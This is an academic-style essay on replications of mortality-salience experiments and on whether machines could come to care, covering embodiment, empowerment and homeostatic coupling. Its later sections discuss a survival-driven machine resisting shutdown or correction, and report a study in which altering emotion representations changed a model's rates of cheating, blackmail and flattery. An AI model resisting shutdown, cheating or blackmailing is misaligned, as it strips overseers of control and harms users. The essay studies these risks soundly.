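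The largest direct test was *Many Labs 4*, in which 21 American laboratories repeated an experiment from 1994. Participants wrote about either their own death or watching television, then rated the author of a pro-American essay and the author of an anti-American one. The theory predicts that a reminder of death will increase the preference for the pro-American author. The project was designed to test whether replications work better with advice from the original researchers, so about half the laboratories followed a procedure based on such advice and the others designed their own. Neither group found the effect (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019). The final paper, by Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022), included about 1,550 people from 17 laboratories after exclusions. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, so the true effect could easily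 be zero.

Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who support the theory, objected that the project had included laboratories that didn't meet its published plan's minimum of 40 people per condition. When they left those laboratories out, they found a significant effect.

Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then analysed the data in all 45 ways that the different exclusion rules allowed. Of these selections, 43 counted against the effect, and the other two favoured it only very weakly. With 2,211 people from all 21 laboratories, the results were about ten times as likely if there was no effect as if every laboratory had the same positive effect. The selections that Chatard and his colleagues preferred kept between 225 and 699 people from seven laboratories, too few to show whether there was an effect. The objection about the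 plan may be fair, but accepting it leaves only a small part of the data to support an effect.

At least one of the original researchers also objected to the timing, saying they would not have run the study between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump. Political tension might well have changed how Americans reacted to an essay criticising their country. But if an election can hide the effect, it is hard to see how fear of death could be as powerful a motive as the theory claims.

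Many Labs 4 measured patriotism, so it doesn't directly test whether reminders of death affect punishment or generosity. Sætrevik and Sjåstad's *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* tests this more directly, because its measures included willingness to help others as well as patriotism. They tested 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States, and the effects failed to replicate. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) report several more failures in *Not so terrifying after all?*, and the effect was not reliably different from zero when they combined their results.

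One part of the theory has replicated better. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested whether writing about death brings death to mind. About 3,400 students in 11 countries wrote about either death or dental pain, and some of them then completed word fragments such as "COFF_ _", which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Of the six fragments that could become words about death, students who had written about death completed an average of 0.17 more that way, so the reminder had a weak effect. The effect was stronger immediately afterwards than after a delay. Many terror management researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people push the idea of death away at first. Rife and colleagues suggest that the usual reminders may be too weak to change how people defend their values. That would explain the failed replications without refuting the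 theory, but it would also make the enormous effects reported in 1989 harder to believe.

### Twenty-five cents

The best evidence that reminders of death can increase generosity comes from Bruine de Bruin and Ulqinaku (2021), *Effect of mortality salience on charitable donations*. They asked 5,376 American adults how much of $5 they would give to a charity if chosen to receive the money, then carried out the choices of 100 people picked at random. Half the participants answered three questions about fear of death before deciding, and half answered them afterwards. Those who got the questions first chose to give $3.65 on average, and the others $3.40. The difference is small, at 0.12 standard deviations, but it is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this large, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance.

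The details don't fit terror management theory very well. The effect was no weaker for international charities than for national ones. How much people gave didn't correlate with how much they feared death, and the two were only slightly related after the researchers controlled for other differences. People who had already made their decision feared death less, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. Bruine de Bruin and Ulqinaku conclude that fear of death probably wasn't the main reason for the extra giving.

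Another possible reason for the extra 25 cents is that the questions made people think about their loved ones, which might have had the same effect without any mention of death. Two of the three questions asked whether death was frightening because it would cut people off from loved ones or bring sorrow to relatives and friends. The comparison group answered no questions before deciding. Asking a third group about a long separation from their family would help distinguish the two explanations. Bruine de Bruin and Ulqinaku cite the 2010 analysis, which found that the choice of comparison group made no difference, but that analysis relied on the same published experiments whose effects now look inflated.

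### A shorter future

Age made a larger difference than the reminder did. People under 30 gave an average of $2.82, and people aged 70 or over gave $3.81. Bruine de Bruin and Ulqinaku suggest that the psychologist Laura Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory could explain this. She argues that people who expect a long future prepare for it by learning things and making new contacts. When time seems short, people care more about what is emotionally rewarding now, which often means being with those they already know well.

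Her evidence is about people's sense of how much time they have left, which can last for years, rather than the few minutes after a questionnaire. In one series of studies, she and her colleagues asked people whether they would rather spend half an hour with a close relative, a new acquaintance or the author of a book they had read. Older people tended to choose the relative. Younger people had no such preference unless they imagined that they were about to move across the country alone. When older people imagined that a medical advance would give them another twenty healthy years, their preference for the relative largely disappeared. In another study, young men with symptoms of HIV, when it was usually fatal, thought about possible companions much as old people did.

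The imagined move shows that Carstensen's theory is about limited time rather than death. An immortal who had to leave a city next month might also want to spend the last evenings with old friends. The theory therefore gives some support to Scheffler's view that scarce time makes people set priorities.

The theory isn't mainly about morality either. Spending a free half-hour with a sister instead of a stranger doesn't make someone a better person, and a stronger attachment to their own circle could make them less fair to everyone else. The age difference in donations may not show that a shortening future increases concern for strangers, because it has many other possible causes. It remained when the researchers took income and religion into account, but people born in the 1940s may always have given more than people born in the 1990s will. Giving also levelled off from midlife, whereas one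 might expect it to rise fastest towards the end of life if a shortening future were the cause.

### Being reminded and being mortal

These experiments test the effect of thinking about death for a few minutes. They don't test the effect of being mortal or of knowing about death, because everyone in the comparison groups was also going to die, and nearly all of them knew it. Similarly, one of the comparison groups in 1989 wrote about food, but we wouldn't use their answers to work out how the need to eat has shaped human life.

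This also limits what the failed replications can show. Perhaps a lifetime of knowing about death has already had its full effect on adults, so one more reminder adds nothing. The failures are compatible with that idea, but anyone who holds it can no longer cite the successful experiments as evidence. A more informative study would follow people for years, for example from before a serious diagnosis until well after recovery, and check whether they treat strangers differently. But illness also brings pain, dependence and other people's kindness, and any of these, rather than the thought of death, could cause a change.

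Even if better experiments confirmed everything terror management theory predicts, people would be giving to charity, punishing prostitutes and sympathising with racists partly to control their own fear of death. Mortality would then make people more loyal to whatever values they already have. But a gift made to calm the giver's own fear doesn't show moral concern for the people it helps.

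## Whether a machine could come to care

In 1979, the philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers don't "give a damn". He meant that they have no self for events to harm or embarrass. In one of his examples, which appears in Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a dog on campus frightened a friend's pet white rat, and the rat ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. To translate this into German, a translator has to choose between words for "sheepish" that mean simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought that only someone who appreciated the friend's embarrassment could choose correctly, and that only a being whose own self matters to it could appreciate that embarrassment.

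His argument depends on the premise that only something that can feel embarrassed can understand embarrassment. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) objects that a system might understand such feelings without simulating them, and that even if it had to simulate them, it wouldn't have to feel them. Progress in translation has made this reply more plausible. A current language model would very probably choose *verlegen*, the word for embarrassed, whether or not anything could embarrass it. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin 2025) defends a deeper version of the premise, that understanding requires caring and taking responsibility. If that is right, even a perfect translation isn't a sign of understanding, so Haugeland can't use the difficulty of translating the story as evidence for his premise.

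The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, in *Reckoning and Judgment*, distinguishes reckoning, the calculation that computers excel at, from judgment, which he says is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". He uses "judgment" more narrowly than this discussion has, since a system that classed every act correctly without caring about any of them would only be reckoning. That system lacks judgment by definition, but Smith also makes the substantive claim that nothing in AI as people currently conceive it could produce the commitment. He thinks a committed system would have to distinguish things from its own representations of them, and care about the difference. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* connects this with the fact that living things can die of their mistakes. That gives a mouse a reason to perceive the world accurately,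 but people also care about accuracy when they are in no danger, as when a historian worries about the date of a minor treaty.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that better programs would be enough. He argues that brains evolved to keep bodies alive, that emotions are part of how they do so, and that we can't separate what a brain does from its living material as we can separate software from a computer. Experience may therefore depend on life, in which case a computer that simulated a brain perfectly would still feel nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Seth considers this view plausible but unproven. It depends on the premise that experience comes from life itself and not just from an organisation that a computer could copy. The conclusion that computers can't care also depends on the premise that caring requires experience. Many people would accept that premise, because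 it sounds odd to say that something cares about a child but feels nothing whatever happens to her. But a machine without experience might still respond to the child's needs as dependably as a caring person would.

### Death without a reset

Haugeland, Smith and Seth all leave open the possibility that a machine of some other kind could care. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, propose one. Their group includes Antonio Damasio, and they want machines that people can trust to look after the elderly or help in disasters. Their proposal, first posted in October 2025, borrows terms from Heidegger but turns them into conditions that an engineer could build:

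1. An agent has sensors, parts that act, and a policy, which turns what it senses into actions. In most simulations, events in the simulated world can't damage these. An embodied agent is part of its world, so a fall can break its arm or blind its camera.
2. Some states are terminal, which means that nothing the agent does there makes any difference and nobody resets it. An agent that faces such states is mortal.
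3. Bodies run down, so an agent that does nothing drifts towards a terminal state. To last, it needs a homeostatic drive to keep its condition within safe limits.
4. The agent can't foresee every danger, so over a long period it does best by keeping many options open.
5. Other agents can increase or reduce those options, so it pays to understand them and keep them in good condition.
6. The boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on what it can reliably predict and control. A dependable partner can come to count as part of the agent, which then looks after the partner as it looks after itself.

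The condition that nobody resets the agent matters because, in an ordinary training simulation, the program usually starts again when a character dies, so the learner may have little reason to avoid death. The first three steps are plausible as engineering, but it is harder to say whether a drive to keep options open would lead to care.

### Counting options

Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent's influence over its possible futures its empowerment. Researchers usually measure it as

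*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

where *A* is the agent's action, *S*′ is the state that follows, and *I* is how much information each gives about the other. "Max" means that we use whichever way of choosing actions makes this information greatest. A leaf in a gale could land in thousands of places, but its empowerment is zero because it does nothing to affect where it lands.

If every action has a certain outcome, the measure is simply log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach. Suppose an agent can reach four states by itself, and meets someone it can either help or exploit:

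| Situation | States the agent can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 1 | 0 bits |
| Alone | 4 | 2 bits |
| Helping the other person | 8 | 3 bits |
| Exploiting the other person | 16 | 4 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment will exploit the person, because the measure doesn't account for whose options the agent reduces to increase its own.

Christov-Moore and colleagues answer that exploitation usually benefits the exploiter only in the short term. In an unpredictable world where many losses are permanent, ruining others tends to leave everyone with fewer options, including the exploiter. They compare a solitary strategy to a low peak in a landscape with higher ones. An agent may have to give up some options to others now to have more later.

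Suppose exploitation exhausts the other person, so that the agent can reach only two states in the next period, while a person it has helped recovers and lets it reach 16. If we add the two periods, exploitation gives 4 + 1 = 5 bits and helping gives 3 + 4 = 7, so helping now scores higher. But if the agent can replace the exhausted person with somebody new, exploitation gives 4 + 4 = 8 bits and again scores higher.

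So their answer depends on what the world is like, and they say only that exploitation is "frequently maladaptive". Their argument works best for agents of similar strength that will need each other for a long time. A very capable machine that could replace the people it exploited would have much less reason to help them, though its care would matter most to the people with the least power over it.

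### Agents with needs

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, gave a neural network something like a need. The network had to recognise handwritten digits, and the digits could change its learning rate, which determines how far each error shifts the weights. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered the rate, and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. At intervals, such as every 100 images, the network could apply or skip the current digit's change. It tested the rates with and without the change on recent images and used the one that gave more correct answers.

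The researchers then kept swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that every zero might be labelled a nine, for example. Without swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the network with a need. With a swap every 100 images, the ordinary network fell almost to chance, while the network with a need kept improving.

This may show only that it helps to raise the learning rate when the world changes quickly. Man and colleagues didn't compare their network with common methods that adjust learning automatically. In their published outline of the program, a digit's effect also depends on the network's guess, not on the true label. If the network mistakes a 2 for a 7, it still gets the increase that a 7 would give, whereas an animal that mistakes a poisonous berry for a safe one gets poisoned. At best, the experiment shows that a need can improve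 learning. It didn't test whether a machine could come to care about others, because the network had nobody else to care about.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) added a second agent. They modelled their simplest simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can do nothing. Each has either high or low energy, and at every step an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low unless it gets food.

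The Possessor learns to reduce a number called its drive, which is about 0.05 when its own energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Suppose its energy is high and the Partner's is low. If it eats, it stays high. If it passes the food, it has a 10% chance of dropping, at an average cost of 0.1 × 2.94 ≈ 0.29, and gains nothing. Letting it see that the Partner is hungry doesn't change this calculation. Yoshida and Man therefore also tried coupling the two agents, by making the Partner's need part of the Possessor's drive:

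*D* = *D*(Possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(Partner)

Feeding the Partner now reduces the drive by 0.5 × 2.94 ≈ 1.47, which is well worth the risk. In the simulation, Possessors without coupling rarely shared, even when they could see the Partner's state. Coupled Possessors shared very often if they couldn't see that state. If they could, they shared mainly when the Partner needed food.

In another version, the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor of five squares. It couldn't observe the Partner's energy directly, only a display of five numbers, a little like a facial expression. Both agents produced their displays in the same way, so the Possessor could learn to work out its own energy from its own display and then apply this to the Partner's. The table shows how many steps both agents survived on average, with and without that learning:

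| What the Possessor had | After learning to read displays | Without learning to read them |
|---|---|---|
| A view of the display, but no coupling | 356 | 368 |
| Coupling, but no other view of the display | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 | 1,125 |

A Partner that began at its target energy and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the uncoupled Possessors evidently gave it almost no food. The averages for the coupled agents are uncertain by about 500 to 800 steps, but the difference is still clear. Learning to read the displays seems to help, but the coupled agents did surprisingly well without it, and Yoshida and Man can't fully explain why.

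These Possessors had needs of their own and could observe another's need, yet they helped only when the designers had linked that need to their own. People with psychopathy can also notice someone's distress without treating it as a reason to stop causing it. The link resembles one that Patricia Churchland thinks evolved in mammals, which makes a baby's cries distress its mother.

However, the experiment doesn't fully test the proposal of Christov-Moore and colleagues. The food-sharing simulation restarted whenever either agent had been low on energy for ten steps, and the restart did the Possessor almost no harm, so it wasn't mortal in their sense. In a third version, both agents could move around a field, and an accident could leave either one unable to move until the other fed it. The uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help, although they might need help themselves. But each agent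 had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one, so they could hardly learn the value of having a friend later. A better test would use uncoupled agents that plan far ahead and get no reset.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its freedom of movement to give a pet more, although nobody had told it to help. The agent did this when it represented the pet's states as well as its own, which seems much the same as coupling.

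### Helping as a means

A farmer who feeds her hens well only while they lay eggs isn't showing moral concern, because she doesn't feed them for their own sake. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent's help may begin as a means to its own survival. They hope it becomes more than that when the agent starts to treat a reliable partner as part of itself. But a dishwasher is more predictable than a person, and a person with dementia may be unpredictable and unable to do anything for the machine that looks after them. Reliability is therefore a poor basis for the elderly care that Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind.

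One possible reply is that a motive can differ from the process that produced it. Evolution favoured parental love because it spread the parents' genes, but parents don't love their children for that reason. Similarly, a machine trained where helping was rewarded might come to value helping for its own sake. It would then care, whatever had produced the motive. A machine that recalculated its options before every act would not care, since it would abandon a partner as soon as the partner became useless. Researchers could tell the two machines apart by making the partner useless and checking whether the machine still helped.

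Coupling raises a different doubt, because the Possessor might feed the Partner only to relieve its own discomfort. The psychologist Daniel Batson tested for this motive in people by giving them an easy way to stop watching someone receive electric shocks. Many of those who felt the most sympathy offered to take the shocks themselves instead of leaving. A similar test would let the Possessor make the display show a well-fed Partner without feeding the Partner. In the corridor, the Possessor's drive depended on what it inferred from the display, so a false display would have satisfied that drive as fully as real feeding. A machine that chose the false display would care about the display rather than the Partner.

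### Resets, backups and mortal hardware

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, offers a way to tell whether anything is really at stake in a simulation. The test is whether a condition limits what the system can do, and the condition need not be physical. A language model can ignore or contradict a sentence that describes an empty battery, but an empty battery stops a machine whatever the machine represents. By this test, the agents in Yoshida and Man's field had a real need for energy, because they couldn't move without it. Their deaths were less real, since the program restarted. The test can't show whether they felt hungry, so it doesn't answer Seth.

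Even a machine with a real body may have a backup, since engineers can save its weights and load them into another body, as with the being restored from a nightly copy. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that death is relative to the agent. Somebody else may restore its parts, but from its own point of view its power to act has ended. They define a terminal state as one that leaves the agent no way to continue according to its own model of the world. But a machine that knew about its backups would model its destruction as only an interruption. A machine that didn't know, like the man who drank the elixir by mistake, would be just as careful as a mortal one. Its designers would then have to hide the truth from it, which is awkward if the aim is to build trust.

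In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton proposed "mortal computation", which would make such backups impossible, though his aim was to save energy. Ordinary software is "immortal" because people can copy it to new hardware when the old hardware fails. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) explains that a mortal computer's knowledge is inseparable from the physical device that learned it, including the device's quirks, and disappears when the device fails. Such a device can save energy by processing information where it stores it. In ordinary computers, moving data between a separate memory chip and the processor can take nearly 100 times as much energy as the calculation itself.

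Ororbia and Friston think there is a deeper benefit, because they regard intelligence as tied to an agent's persistence in a world that could destroy it. They also discuss machines that include living nerve tissue, which might answer Seth's doubts better than a chip could. But mortal hardware by itself only gives a machine something to lose. An old violin has a sound that nobody can copy exactly and that will disappear when the wood breaks, but the violin doesn't care whether it breaks. The machine would still need a drive to preserve itself and, separately, some concern for others.

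Being copyable also doesn't rule out concern for others. A machine with a backup could look after a patient who has none and whose death would still be final. If a machine learned concern by facing real danger alongside others, a copy of it on safe hardware would start with the same concern, so mortality might be necessary for learning concern but not for having it. But if the copy kept learning in safety, it might gradually lose this concern, which only danger had kept useful.

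### Concern learned from text

Language models may have a different route to concern, because they are trained on a vast amount of text by people who cared about one another. Zare describes a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Sofroniew and colleagues found internal representations of emotion concepts that worked across many contexts. Related emotions had similar representations, and the main differences among the representations corresponded roughly to how pleasant and how intense the emotions are. Altering these representations changed the model's preferences and how often it cheated to score well on a task, resorted to blackmail or flattered the user. The researchers call these states functional emotions and don't claim that the model feels anything.

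The study counts against the idea that a model's emotional language is only superficial, because its representations of emotions affect what it does. But these may not be the model's own emotions. Its representations of the emotions of whoever is speaking overlap with those for characters in stories, and a novelist who understands rage can write a murderer's lines without being angry. Zare accepts that a model trained on human text could acquire the whole arrangement of emotion concepts in this way. Better evidence would be states that reflect what has happened to the system itself and that human text doesn't fully explain.

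Zare also argues that current models lack lasting character, which would require three things. The system would need a condition of its own to maintain, so that some things were good or bad for it. Past events would have to change how it responds, not just be stored in a log it can look up. It would also need a model of itself that connected this history to stable values. A language model can write a thank-you letter, for example, but it usually doesn't remember a kindness and feel an obligation afterwards.

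Zare cites a 2024 study as evidence that models lack stable values of their own. In that study, models expressed less consistent values as conversations got longer. In a 2025 study, researchers could monitor and change a model's character traits by altering its internal activity. The inconsistency is a real weakness, though newer models may be steadier. The 2025 finding is weaker evidence, because brain damage can also change someone's character, and we don't conclude that the person never had one. A model also uses the same weights in every conversation, so it can have fairly stable tendencies even if it remembers nothing.

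Character matters more for some attitudes than for others. Nobody can be grateful for a kindness that has left no trace in them, but a person with severe amnesia can comfort a crying stranger and mean it. So even if Zare is right that models lack character, they might still be able to have concern during a single conversation. A more serious difficulty is that concern in people seems to require feeling, and these studies don't show that models feel.

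Researchers could still test for part of what concern does. They could vary how much a person is suffering while keeping constant how much a human rater would approve of helping, and then do the reverse. They could also alter the model's representation of the suffering directly. If the model's help depended on the suffering and not on the approval, even when helping interfered with its assigned task, that would be good evidence that the person's welfare affected its choices, and much better evidence than the model generating the words "I care".

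### Machines that want to persist

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a machine motivated to survive might resist being switched off or corrected. Being switched off for good leaves the machine with one reachable state, or 0 bits of options, so this is the worst possible outcome under its drive. They hope such a machine would be cautious about anything irreversible, but being switched off is irreversible for the machine, so the same caution could turn it against whoever controls the switch.

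They reply that a powerful machine with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares our priorities. Nobody has tested that comparison. A machine that depended on people might well cooperate with them, but a drive to keep its options open would also give it a reason to depend on them less.

Man and colleagues raise the same danger and mention a possible remedy, giving machines feelings for others as well as for themselves. Yoshida and Man's formula shows that the strength of the feelings for others matters. If both agents are low on energy, eating reduces the coupled Possessor's drive by 2.94 and sharing reduces it by only 1.47, so the Possessor eats first. It would feed the Partner first only if the Partner's need had a weight above 1.

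Designers could also leave out the Possessor's own need and keep only the Partner's, though Yoshida and Man didn't try this. Zare might object that a machine with no needs of its own would have no stake in the outcome, so the concern wouldn't be its own. But Zare also says that giving a machine such a stake doesn't make its values good, and that a self-preserving system can be dangerous. A machine that responded only to its patient's needs might still resist being switched off while feeding the patient, but it would have no reason to object if another machine took over.
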